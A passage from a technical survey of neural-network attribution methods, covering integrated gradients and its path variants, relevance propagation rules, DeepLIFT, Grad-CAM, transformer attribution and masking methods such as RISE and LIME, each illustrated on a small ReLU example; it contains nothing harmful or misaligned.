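A computer approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at m points on the line, which takes m forward and m backward passes. The gradient at one point doesn't depend on the gradient at another, so they can be computed in parallel. With one point at the middle of each of four equal steps, α takes the values 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8. The small network's ReLU is active at the last three, so the estimate is ¾ of (2, 1), or (1.5, 0.75).

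These scores add up to 2.25 instead of 2. The difference of 0.25 is called the completeness gap, and it shows that more steps are needed. Computing it takes only the outputs at the input and the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct value, though they needed 100 to 1,000 for a translation network.

The gap doesn't always shrink steadily as the number of steps increases. Three steps happen to give the small network's scores exactly, while eight steps leave a gap of −0.125. With 100 steps, the gap cannot exceed 0.015. Even when the gap is small, individual scores can be wrong, because an overestimate for one feature can cancel an underestimate for another. A safer check is to double the number of steps and see whether the scores change.

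Sundararajan and colleagues used the method to find faults in networks. In a network that sorted questions by the type of answer they call for, the scores showed that the word "charles" counted as evidence for a yes-or-no question. In another network, which predicted molecular activity, several atoms had identical scores although their neighbours differed. The researchers traced this to the architecture, which did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms.

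### Other paths from baseline to input

Nothing in the proof of completeness requires a straight line. For any smooth path γ from x′ to x, the scores

φi = ∫₀¹ ∂f(γ(α))/∂xi · γi′(α) dα

also add up to f(x) − f(x′), where γi′(α) is the speed at which feature i moves. The individual scores, however, depend on the path, as the small network shows:

| Path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
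|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 4/3 | 2/3 |
| x1 first, then x2 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 first, then x1 | 2 | 0 |

Researchers began looking for other paths for images because the straight line gives noisy maps. With a black baseline, the straight line brightens all the pixels at the same rate. In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) measured the gradient along such a line and found it about ten times as large as the rate at which the output was changing. Most of the gradient pointed away from the path. Irrelevant pixels can therefore pick up positive and negative scores, and completeness doesn't prevent this because those scores can cancel in the sum.

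An earlier alternative, Blur IG, starts from a heavily blurred image and gradually sharpens it. Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020), in *Attribution in Scale and Space*, chose Gaussian blur because it never creates new bright or dark spots, so the path cannot introduce features that the image lacks. In practice the most blurred image is the baseline, and the user has to choose how blurred it should be, although Xu and colleagues say the method needs no baseline. Blur IG also shows the level of detail at which a network recognises something. A steel arch bridge got most of its score while the image was still quite blurred, but a Maltese dog did so only once fine detail appeared.

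In one example from the Blur IG paper, a network correctly labelled a container as eggnog. Blur IG highlighted the packaging label, while ordinary integrated gradients highlighted the top of the container. The researchers looked at similar containers without the label, and the network classified those as water jugs. This is stronger evidence for Blur IG's explanation than the map's appearance, but it is only one example.

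Kapishnikov and colleagues proposed Guided IG, which adapts the path to the network. At each step it moves only the 10% of unfinished pixels with the smallest gradients towards their final values, which keeps the path away from steep regions for as long as possible. Each step depends on the one before, so the steps for a single image cannot run in parallel. On the small network, Guided IG gives (4/3, 2/3) again if tied features move together, because the function is linear once the ReLU is active.

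It did better than the straight line on photographs, but not on every task. The test measured how well the scores picked out the pixels that people had marked as the object, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On ImageNet photographs with one network, the result rose from 0.655 with the straight line to 0.712. On retinal scans it fell from 0.833 to 0.619, below the 0.643 of a simple edge detector that does not use the network. Forcing the path to return to the straight line at 20 points raised the result on the scans to 0.863. The test measures agreement with people, so an accurate method would do worse on a network that relies on the background.

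*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, from May 2026, builds its path from the image alone. It treats the difference between the image and the baseline as a matrix and splits it into components with the same factorisation that describes Muon's updates. Components with large singular values mostly hold outlines and broad contrasts, while those with small ones hold fine texture and noise. The path brings in the large components first:

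γ(α) = x′ + Σk gk(α) · σk · uk · vkᵀ

Here σk is the k-th singular value, uk and vk are its singular vectors, and gk(α) rises from 0 to 1. Component k starts to appear at α = (1 − ω)(1 − σk/σ1) and is complete once α has increased by ω. With ω = 0.4, the value used in the experiments, the largest component appears between α = 0 and 0.4, and a component half as large appears between 0.3 and 0.7. Setting ω to 1 gives the straight-line path.

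The paper compares methods by DiffID, which adds and removes pixels in order of their scores and measures the effect on the prediction. These are its results on ImageNet for three networks:

| Method | ResNet18 | VGG16 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.104 | 0.188 | 0.138 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.159 | 0.240 | 0.192 |
| Guided IG | 0.251 | 0.281 | 0.303 |
| Blur IG | 0.312 | 0.326 | 0.347 |
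| Spectral Integrated Gradients | 0.342 | 0.374 | 0.378 |

The method took 1.21 seconds per image, against 1.05 for ordinary integrated gradients. Blur IG scored higher on photographs of pets with ResNet18 (0.546 against 0.521), and in a small trial on text the new path came close to the straight line's results only when ω was large. The path is mathematically the best way to rebuild an image from a limited number of components, but the paper stresses that this does not make the scores more faithful to the network.

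The table doesn't isolate the effect of the path, because Blur IG starts from a blurred image and the other path methods from a black one. Part of Blur IG's lead over the straight line may therefore come from its starting image.

Paths that don't depend on the network are better for comparing optimisers. The straight, blurred and spectral paths are the same for any two networks, so a difference in scores must come from the networks' gradients along that path. Guided IG takes a different path for each network, so a difference in scores can come from the paths as well as from the functions the networks compute. The method in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) has the same problem, because its paths also depend on the model. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) instead follows causal links between the features and needs those links as input.

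### Do the axioms single out one method?

Completeness alone constrains the scores very little because, as Wang and colleagues point out, it gives only one equation for d unknowns. On the small network, even the scores (5, −3) would satisfy it.

Sundararajan and colleagues argued that stronger requirements lead to integrated gradients. They first argued that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, completeness and linearity. Linearity requires the scores for a weighted sum of two networks to be the same weighted sum of their scores. They then argued that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry. Preserving symmetry means that two features get equal scores if swapping them never changes the output and their values are equal in both the input and the baseline.

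Both steps have gaps. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) considers f = x1·x2 with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0). A path that goes through (0, 1) and (1, 1) meets all four requirements of the first step, but its scores are (1, −1). The second feature gets −1 although it is 0 in both the input and the baseline. The four requirements therefore allow methods that few people would accept.

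*Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (2021) identifies the gap in the second step. Symmetry applies only when the two features have equal values, so a method can follow the straight line in those cases and a curved path in all others without violating symmetry.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn repaired the argument by adding requirements. For the second step, they consider only monotone paths, along which no feature reverses direction, and they require that a change of units not change the scores. For example, converting a temperature and its baseline from Celsius to Fahrenheit should make no difference. For every feature that differs from its baseline, a change of units can set the baseline to 0 and the input to 1. Symmetry then applies to all of these features, so they must move together, which gives the straight line.

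Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove three other characterisations, each of which depends on a requirement that a reasonable person could reject. One requirement, proportionality, is that if the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, each feature's score must be proportional to its value. They admit that this makes more sense for its original purpose, sharing costs or profits among investors, than for neural networks.

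Without such extra requirements, averages over several paths, such as the Shapley value, remain possible. Sundararajan and colleagues compare integrated gradients with the Shapley value on min(x1, x2), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives x1 the full score of 1, because x1 is the smaller value all along the line from baseline to input, while the Shapley value gives each feature ½. They call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

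In another example, f = x1¹⁰⁰·x2 with both features at 2 and a baseline of zero, the Shapley value splits the output equally between the features, whereas integrated gradients gives x1 100/101 of it. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find integrated gradients' division fairer. That is reasonable if a feature's exponent should count, but setting either feature to zero makes the output zero, which is a good argument for equal shares.

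Xu and colleagues also question symmetry, objecting that it ignores where pixels lie and so suits text better than images. They justify Blur IG with rules about how an image may change along the path. Kapishnikov and colleagues add that the straight line is needed only if symmetry must hold for every possible function, and that other paths can preserve it for the one network under study.

*From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) proves that, for a fixed smooth path, the paper's axioms allow only one formula for the scores, the path integral given above. The choice of path remains open, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that any single method is best for every purpose. Sarpong and Commey similarly treat a disagreement between two methods as a question of which axioms the user prefers. The axioms rule out some methods, including the plain gradient where completeness matters, but they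 cannot show that (4/3, 2/3) is the only correct answer for the small network.

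## Relevance propagation and class activation maps

Unlike integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, DeepLIFT and Grad-CAM give scores that depend on how a network's layers are arranged. Relevance propagation and DeepLIFT pass scores backwards from unit to unit until they reach the input, while Grad-CAM stops at a late layer and computes its map there.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

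Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in 2015. The output unit starts with a relevance equal to the output, f(x). Each unit then divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to its value in the forward pass. Suppose unit j receives the activations a_i through the weights w_ij and has the bias b_j, so that the sum entering its ReLU is z_j = Σ_i a_i·w_ij + b_j. The relevance of input i is then

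R_i = Σ_j (a_i·w_ij / z_j) · R_j

where the sum runs over all the units that i feeds into. A ReLU has one input and one output, so relevance passes through it unchanged. At the input layer, R_i is the attribution of feature i. The whole procedure takes one forward and one backward pass.

In the small network at (1, 1), x1 contributes 2, x2 contributes 1 and the bias contributes −1, so z = 2. The relevance to divide is also 2, so each term gets relevance equal to its contribution. Relevance is conserved from layer to layer if the biases' shares are counted.

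Gradient times input also gives the scores (2, 1). If c_j denotes unit j's relevance divided by its activation, the rule becomes c_i = Σ_j w_ij·c_j, because an active ReLU unit has a_j = z_j. Backpropagation uses the same formula for the gradient. Sarpong and Commey list the equivalence for ReLU networks without biases, but it also holds with biases if b_j stays in the denominator. The basic rule therefore gives the same scores as gradient times input on such networks, and practical versions of LRP modify the rule.

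The **ε rule** adds a small constant to the size of the denominator:

R_i = Σ_j a_i·w_ij / (z_j + ε·sign(z_j)) · R_j

The ε term helps when a unit's positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 5 and −4.9, for example, their sum z_j is only 0.1, and the basic rule passes back 50 and −49 times the unit's relevance. The ε term shrinks these shares and absorbs some of the relevance.

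The **αβ rule** handles positive and negative contributions separately. Write [u]⁺ for max(u, 0) and [u]⁻ for max(−u, 0). In the form that *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) gives,

R_i = Σ_j (α·[a_i·w_ij]⁺ / P_j − β·[a_i·w_ij]⁻ / N_j) · R_j

where P_j adds up the positive contributions to unit j and N_j the sizes of the negative ones, both including the bias. Conservation requires α − β = 1. With α = 1 and β = 0, the rule ignores negative contributions altogether, so it cannot show that a feature counted against a class. There is also a **γ rule**, which multiplies positive weights by 1 + γ before applying the basic rule, and so favours positive contributions without discarding the rest.

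The bias needs a decision of its own. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, describe three options. The bias can keep its relevance as if it were an extra unit, its share can go to the inputs in equal parts, or the rule can leave it out. On the small network these choices matter a good deal:

| Rule | x1 | x2 | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Basic, bias share divided equally between the inputs | 1.5 | 0.5 | – |
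| Basic, bias left out of the denominator | 4/3 | 2/3 | – |
| ε rule, ε = 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| αβ rule, α = 1, β = 0 | 4/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| αβ rule, α = 2, β = 1 | 8/3 | 4/3 | −2 |
| γ rule, γ = 1 | 1.6 | 0.8 | −0.4 |

Every row adds up to 2 except the ε rule's, where ε absorbs the missing 0.4. In practice, ε is much smaller. LRP is thus a family of methods, and a paper that reports an LRP map without its rules leaves out much of the method. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* recommends that researchers justify the rule they choose for each layer.

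### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje published in 2017, propagates differences from a baseline. It runs the network on both the input and the baseline and records how much each unit changes. For a unit whose summed input changes by Δz and whose output changes by Δa, the rescale rule uses the ratio Δa/Δz in place of the gradient. A feature that feeds this unit through the weight w_i gets

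φi = w_i · (x_i − x′_i) · Δa/Δz

In deeper networks, the ratios and weights multiply along each route from the input to the output, and the score is the sum of these products over all routes.

When the input changes from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the sum entering the small network's ReLU rises by 3, from −1 to 2, and the output rises by 2, from 0 to 2. The ratio of the output's change to the sum's change is 2/3, so the scores are (4/3, 2/3), which add up to the change in the output. The bias cancels because it is the same in both runs.

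The rule also works under saturation. In the earlier saturated example, 1 − max(0, 1 − x) at x = 2 with a baseline of 0, the ReLU's input falls by 2 and its output by 1. The ratio is ½, so the feature's change of 2 gets the full score of 1.

Both results match integrated gradients. This is always true for a single ReLU, because the sum entering it changes at a steady rate along the straight line and Δa/Δz is the average slope. In a deeper network, the sums entering later units don't change steadily, so the two methods can differ. DeepLIFT approximates integrated gradients with only two forward passes and one backward pass, but adding steps can't improve the approximation because DeepLIFT has no step count to adjust.

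### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2017, is mainly a method for convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides small filters over the image and produces a stack of grids, or channels, each of which records where one pattern appears. Write A^k_uv for the value of channel k at row u and column v, usually in the last convolutional layer. Grad-CAM first gives each channel a weight, the average gradient of the class score over its n cells:

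w_k = (1/n) · Σ_uv ∂f/∂A^k_uv

It then adds up the weighted channels and clips the result at zero:

M_uv = max(0, Σ_k w_k · A^k_uv)

The clipping leaves only the regions that count in favour of the class. In the taxonomy of Deng and colleagues, Grad-CAM belongs with gradient times input because it multiplies activations by averaged gradients.

The map is coarse because it has the same resolution as the last convolutional layer. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, that layer typically outputs a grid of 7 by 7 cells, so each cell corresponds to a block of 32 by 32 pixels. Software then stretches the grid to the size of the photograph, which gives the highlighted regions their smooth edges.

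Averaging the gradient loses more detail. The small network has no convolutional layer, but x1 and x2 can stand in for two cells of one channel. Their gradients are 2 and 1, so the channel's weight is 1.5 and both cells score 1.5, despite their different gradients. Now suppose a second channel has a weight of −1 and a value of 2 in the second cell only. That cell's sum becomes 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. Clipping changes this to 0, so the map no longer shows that the cell held evidence against the class.

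### Two networks, one function

Methods that use the layers can explain the same function in different ways. Sundararajan and colleagues made this point with networks that differ only in how they arrange their ReLUs, such as

- max(0, max(0, x1) − 1 − max(0, x2))
- max(0, max(0, x1 − 1) − max(0, x2))

The two networks give the same output for every input. The output is 1 at (3, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0). In the first network, the sum entering the outer ReLU rises from −1 to 1 and the output rises from 0 to 1, so DeepLIFT's ratio is ½ and the scores are (1.5, −0.5). In the second, the −1 is inside the inner ReLU, whose input rises by 3 and whose output rises by 2. The outer ReLU passes on the full change in its input, so the scores are (2, −1).

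LRP gives the same two answers if biases are left out of the denominators. LRP's basic rule gives (3, −1) for both networks, as does gradient times input. Integrated gradients satisfies implementation invariance and gives (1.5, −0.5) for both.

A defender of propagation can reply that the layers are part of what needs explaining. *Playing the Network Backward* takes a similar position, describing Shapley-based methods as measuring the features' contributions to a black box and propagation as tracing how relevance travels through the network's layers. It treats the two as complementary. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* likewise recommends LRP for auditing what a network has learned to represent.

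The reply is good if the question is about what happens inside the network, but much weaker if it is about how much a prediction depends on each input, because moving a constant from one ReLU to another doesn't change that dependence. Someone comparing optimisers has to decide which of these two questions to ask.

Similar maps can also come from different paths through the network. *Playing the Network Backward* treats the backward pass as a probability distribution over these paths and measures the distance between two such distributions. This distance separated trained networks from ones with randomised weights even where their heat maps looked alike, so it might also reveal internal differences between networks trained with different optimisers.

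The ε rule causes a smaller problem, which can arise even when two networks have identical layers. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the function unchanged. But this raises a z_j of 2 to 20, so an ε of 0.5 absorbs 2.4% of the unit's relevance instead of 20%. Optimisers and weight decay can affect weight sizes, so ε should be small enough that such differences in scale have no visible effect.

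### What breaks in a transformer

Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, contain operations that the basic rules handle badly. In an attention layer, each token has a query, a key and a value, which are lists of numbers computed from the token's current representation. The layer multiplies queries by keys and applies softmax to get the attention weights A. Its output is A·V, a weighted average of the values V. Both A and V depend on the input, so gradient times input counts their product twice. For a product a·b, it assigns a·b to each factor, which adds up to 2ab.

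Normalisation layers cause the reverse problem. LayerNorm subtracts the mean from a token's numbers and divides by their standard deviation, so doubling all the numbers leaves the result almost unchanged. The gradient along the direction that scales them all together is therefore close to zero, and the scores nearly cancel. Achtibat and colleagues note that a simple linear approximation leaves more than 99% of the relevance in the bias term. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified attention heads and LayerNorm as the main causes of unreliable explanations.

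The remedy from that paper, now usually called CP-LRP, treats the attention weights and the standard deviation as constants. This makes both layers linear, so the ordinary rules apply. However, the queries and keys receive no relevance, even though they determine how much each token contributes to the average.

AttnLRP keeps the constant standard deviation but sends relevance through the attention weights as well. It gives each factor of a product half the relevance. For a softmax with inputs z_i and outputs s_i, it uses

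R_i(in) = z_i · (R_i(out) − s_i · Σ_j R_j(out))

which is gradient times input for that one layer. This rule doesn't conserve relevance, and Achtibat and colleagues argue that it shouldn't. A softmax over N zeros returns 1/N for each, so part of its output behaves like a bias and doesn't come from the input.

Neither method needs custom code for the backward pass. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) prove in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that ordinary gradient times input gives the same scores if some quantities are treated as constants when computing the gradient. For a product ab, the program adds ½ab to a copy of ½ab treated as a constant, which leaves the value unchanged and halves the gradient. Their implementation ran about 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original AttnLRP software.

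The halving rule depends on how the program groups its multiplications. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the example x1·x2·x3 at (2, 3, 4), whose output is 24. Computing (x1·x2)·x3 gives the scores (6, 6, 12), while x1·(x2·x3) gives (12, 6, 6). If a single rule covered all three factors, each would get 8. The defence that layers are part of the explanation doesn't justify this dependence on grouping, because the grouping is the programmer's choice rather than something the network learned.

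They also trained a small attention network without softmax on handwritten digits and computed its matrix products in both orders. The AttnLRP scores from the two versions correlated at only 0.79. A standard transformer has a softmax between the two products, which prevents this regrouping. The problem also matters less when comparing optimisers, because every network would normally run the same code.

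### Which rule works better on language models?

Achtibat and colleagues tested attribution methods by removing tokens in order of relevance, first from most to least relevant and then in reverse, and scored each method by the area between the two output curves. For next-word prediction with Llama 2-7B, AttnLRP scored 10.93, CP-LRP 7.85, integrated gradients 4.05 and gradient times input 0.18. On a vision transformer, the rule for the linear layers mattered far more than the treatment of attention. Switching CP-LRP from the ε rule to the γ rule in those layers raised its score from 2.53 to 6.06, close to AttnLRP's 6.19.

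Later comparisons are less one-sided. Arras and colleagues used sentences in which a model must choose between the singular and plural form of a verb, and checked whether the verb's subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens. The test assumes that a model which picks the right form relies on the subject, which is plausible but not certain. For a BERT model that classifies film reviews, You and colleagues compared the scores with leave-one-out, which measures the change in the output when each token is masked in turn. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) tested three models of gene activity, two of them built on language models, by perturbing genes in order of their scores.

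| Study | Model and measure | Attention weights constant | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arras and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B, subject in top two | 0.690 | 0.884 |
| Arras and colleagues | GPT2-small, subject in top two | 0.738 | 0.705 |
| You and colleagues | BERT on short reviews, correlation with leave-one-out | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| You and colleagues | BERT on long reviews, correlation with leave-one-out | 0.26 | 0.25 |
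| *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* | Three models, faithfulness | 1.198, 1.085, 4.948 | 1.283, 0.945, 5.140 |

Neither AttnLRP nor CP-LRP is consistently better. Their order changes between model families, which Arras et al. could not explain, and on GPT2-small both scored below ALTI-Logit, a different decomposition method that reached 0.867. On the short reviews, the order also depends on the test. AttnLRP did slightly better than CP-LRP when words were removed in order of relevance (0.83 against 0.79). You et al. trace much of the disagreement with leave-one-out to the softmax rule, since holding the attention weights constant helped most in the middle and later layers.

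The choice of rule doesn't always matter. In another model that predicts how cells respond to interventions, switching from AttnLRP to constant attention weights left the ranking of genes almost unchanged, with correlations of 0.999 and 0.946. Anyone comparing training runs could use both rules and check whether they lead to the same conclusion.

Attention weights alone are a poor way to explain a prediction, because they are the same for every output and leave out the values, the feed-forward layers and the connections that bypass attention. Attention rollout, which multiplies the weights across layers, scored only 0.017, −0.002 and 0.885 on the three gene-activity models.

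### Extending the rules

Transformers also use positional encodings, which represent the order of the tokens. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier methods gave these encodings no relevance, and add rules for them. On multiple-choice questions with Llama 3-8B, one faithfulness score rose from AttnLRP's 0.365 to 0.377, and an error measure fell from 66.4 to 61.3. The gain depends on keeping a separate positional score for each layer and adding up only the positive parts. On film reviews with Llama 2-7B, the method scored 0.796 with this step and 0.759 without it, while AttnLRP scored 0.779.

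New architectures have usually required new rules. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) defines rules for 47 basic operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, rather than for whole layers. These rules covered 99.92% of the operations in 15 architectures, including speech models and Mamba, a language model architecture without attention. In a question-answering test, the highest-scoring token fell within the correct answer 93.70% of the time for RoBERTa-large and 95.06% for Flan-T5-large.

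Propagation can also score a network's internal components. The direct way to do this is activation patching, which replaces one component's activation with its value from another prompt and records the change in the output. This is slow because every component needs its own run, so researchers often approximate it with gradients. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) replaced those gradients with LRP coefficients and tested the method on 100 pairs of prompts in which the model has to work out who receives an object. For the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching rose from 0.006 to 0.956. Activation patching changes the network's actual computation, so agreement with it is stronger evidence than a cleaner heat map would be.

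In 2026, *Layer-wise Target Propagation* reported the highest faithfulness among the methods it compared on two open language models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-32B. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether attribution scores help to diagnose real mistakes. They applied AttnLRP to the difference between the logits of a wrong token and a better alternative, using failures in mathematics, coding, instruction following and long tasks with tools. The alternative had to put the model back on a correct path, and only about 200 of 926 failures yielded a suitable pair of tokens. The scores were informative for only some of those pairs.

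## Masking the input and fitting a local model

Masking methods need much less access to a network than relevance propagation does. They hide parts of the input, run the network on what remains and compare the outputs. Most therefore work on any model that returns a score, including one available only through an online interface. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) sorts these methods by how they remove features, which output they track and how they turn the results into an explanation.

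With a baseline of (0, 0), the small network has only four masked outputs: 0 with neither feature present, 1 with x1 alone, 0 with x2 alone and 2 with both. The methods below each use some or all of these four numbers but give different scores.

### Occlusion

Occlusion removes one feature at a time and records how far the output falls:

φi = f(x) − f(x with feature i replaced)

To test whether a network located the object or relied on its surroundings, Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian", and "tennis ball" became the most probable label. The experiments also showed that strong activity inside a network does not guarantee that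 the output depends on it. In a picture of a car, the strongest feature map in the last convolutional layer responded to text on the car, but the classification depended most on the wheel.

In the small network, removing x1 lowers the output from 2 to 0 and removing x2 lowers it from 2 to 1, so the occlusion scores are (2, 1). They add up to 3, more than the output of 2, because x2 adds 1 only when x1 is present. Removing either feature removes that 1, so it is included in both scores.

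Features that can substitute for each other cause the opposite error. The output of max(x1, x2) at (1, 1) stays at 1 when either feature is removed, so both score 0, although removing both would reduce it to 0. A photograph with two dogs could produce the same result for the class "dog".

### Random masks

RISE, short for Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation, hides many parts at once. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, define a pixel's importance as the average output over all random masks that leave the pixel visible:

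φi = E[f(x ⊙ M) | Mi = 1]

Here M is a random mask of zeros and ones, and ⊙ multiplies the mask and the image pixel by pixel. With N sampled masks, the estimate is the sum of the masks, each multiplied by the model's output for that masked image, divided by N times the average mask value.

Masking each pixel independently would allow an enormous number of masks, and small scattered changes can greatly alter a network's output. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore drew 7 by 7 grids of zeros and ones, enlarged them smoothly to the size of the photograph and shifted them by a random amount. They used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another. For a photograph of sheep that the network had also labelled "cow", the map showed that the evidence for "cow" came from the one black sheep.

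In the small network, the outputs with x1 present are 1 and 2, and those with x2 present are 0 and 2. If each feature is present half the time, the RISE scores are (1.5, 1). A third feature that the network ignored would score 0.75, the average of all four outputs, rather than 0, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Subtracting from each score the average output when that feature is absent gives (1.5, 0.5), which are also the coefficients of a linear fit to the four outputs.

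One test of an explanation deletes pixels in order of importance, and a lower score is better. On ImageNet photographs with a ResNet50 network, RISE scored 0.108, LIME 0.122, Grad-CAM 0.123 and a sliding square 0.142. The comparison between RISE and LIME is uneven because RISE used 8,000 samples and LIME used 1,000.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed fitting a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input. Their method is called LIME, for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, and its general objective is

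ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of L(f, g, πx) + Ω(g)

G is a family of simple models, L measures how badly g approximates f near x, and Ω penalises complexity. The usual version defines these as follows.

The simplified features z′ are zeros and ones that record which words or image patches are present. The network may use different features internally, such as numerical representations of words. To produce a sample, LIME randomly chooses how many parts to keep, then which ones. It converts z′ back into a real input z, with absent patches greyed out, and runs the network on z.

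The simple model is linear, g(z′) = w0 + Σi wi·z′i, and its coefficients wi are the attributions. Ribeiro and colleagues' formula has no intercept w0, but the fits below include one. The loss weights each squared error by how close the sample is to the original:

L = Σz πx(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², with πx(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D is a distance, such as cosine distance for text, and σ is the kernel width, which sets how quickly the weights fall off.

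The penalty Ω is infinite if more than K coefficients are nonzero, and zero otherwise. Finding the best K features exactly would mean trying every combination. LIME instead selects them with the lasso, a regression that pushes small coefficients to zero, and then refits the selected ones by weighted least squares:

w = (ZᵀΠZ)⁻¹ ZᵀΠy

Each row of Z contains a 1 for the intercept, followed by the selected entries of one z′. Π is a diagonal matrix of proximity weights, and y contains the network's outputs. KernelSHAP uses the same regression, with weights chosen so that the coefficients estimate Shapley values.

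With equal weights, the small network's four outputs give coefficients of (1.5, 0.5) and an intercept of −0.25:

| x1 present | x2 present | Network | Linear model | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| yes | no | 1 | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| no | yes | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| yes | yes | 2 | 1.75 | 0.25 |

The errors all have the same size because they all come from one interaction between the two features. On these four inputs, the network computes z′1 + z′1·z′2. The first term is already linear. The second is the interaction, which adds 1 only when both features are present, and its best linear approximation is ½z′1 + ½z′2 − ¼. The fit therefore splits the interaction equally between the features and misses each point by a quarter of the interaction's size.

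The coefficients alone do not reveal this, so a LIME explanation should include the error of its linear fit. Suppose the four outputs were 0, 1, 1 and 0, so that the output is 1 when exactly one feature is present. The best linear fit has coefficients of (0, 0) and misses every point by 0.5, so both features look irrelevant even though they alone determine the output. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (Zhang, 2026) raises the same objection to linear models of how training tasks affect a network, and replaces them with kernel models that can represent interactions between pairs of tasks.

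The limit K can hide features too. With K = 1, LIME would keep x1 at 1.5 and give x2 a score of 0. So a score of 0 may mean only that a feature fell outside the top K.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the simplified features cannot explain some behaviour. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", for example, no set of present and absent patches can explain why. In their best-known example, a classifier distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host" from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class, so measuring accuracy on similar data would not have exposed the problem.

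### Learned masks

Instead of sampling masks, researchers can search for the best one. This usually requires gradients, so the ability to run the model is no longer enough. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, give each pixel u a mask value mu between 0 (deleted) and 1 (kept) and describe two searches:

- **Deletion:** minimise λ·Σu (1 − mu) + f(x masked by m), which looks for the smallest region whose removal destroys the prediction.
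- **Preservation:** minimise λ·Σu mu − f(x masked by m), which looks for the smallest region that is enough to keep it.

The learned mask marks a region of the image rather than dividing the output among features. In one photograph of a truck, another attribution method highlighted the back bumper. Blurring a box over the bumper raised the probability of "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850, while blurring a box chosen using the mask lowered it considerably.

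A search can also find masks that exploit quirks of the network. One mask added swirls along the rim of a cup, and another left a pole in place but added sharp shapes to the sky. Fong and Vedaldi discouraged such solutions by learning a coarse mask, penalising abrupt changes in it and shifting it slightly at random during the search.

The weight λ is harder to justify. In the small network, the preservation search keeps both features if λ is below 1 and neither if it is above 1. No value of λ makes keeping only x1 the single best answer, even though x1 is the more useful feature. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) objects that the output, the mask's size and its smoothness have no common unit, so masks found with different penalties are not comparable.

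They fix the mask's area instead and search for the mask of that size that gives the highest output. If the mask may keep only one of the small network's features, the search picks x1. Repeating the search for several areas shows how much of the image the network needs. For a photograph of a porcupine, keeping about 15% of the image gave a higher class score than the whole photograph, which suggests that some of the rest lowered the score.

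### Choosing the settings

**Patch size.** If the patch is too small, the surrounding pixels still supply the information it hides, so the map shows weak, scattered scores even on the object. A patch that is too large gives neighbouring parts nearly the same score and blurs the object into its background. For their occlusion comparison, Petsiuk and colleagues moved a 64 by 64 pixel patch 8 pixels at a time, which takes 441 runs on a 224 by 224 photograph.

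With too few samples, the map changes whenever the random seed does. Petsiuk and colleagues found background noise in some RISE maps even with thousands of masks, especially when objects varied in size. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty that fitting LIME introduces. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many. Using the same masks for two networks avoids differences between their maps that come only from the sampling.

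**Kernel width.** The width decides what counts as local, and on the small network it changes the scores smoothly. If D² is the number of features removed, the weighted fit gives:

| Kernel width σ | Score of x1 | Score of x2 | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 0.98 | −0.96 |
| 1 | 1.73 | 0.73 | −0.53 |
| 2 | 1.56 | 0.56 | −0.32 |
| very large | 1.50 | 0.50 | −0.25 |

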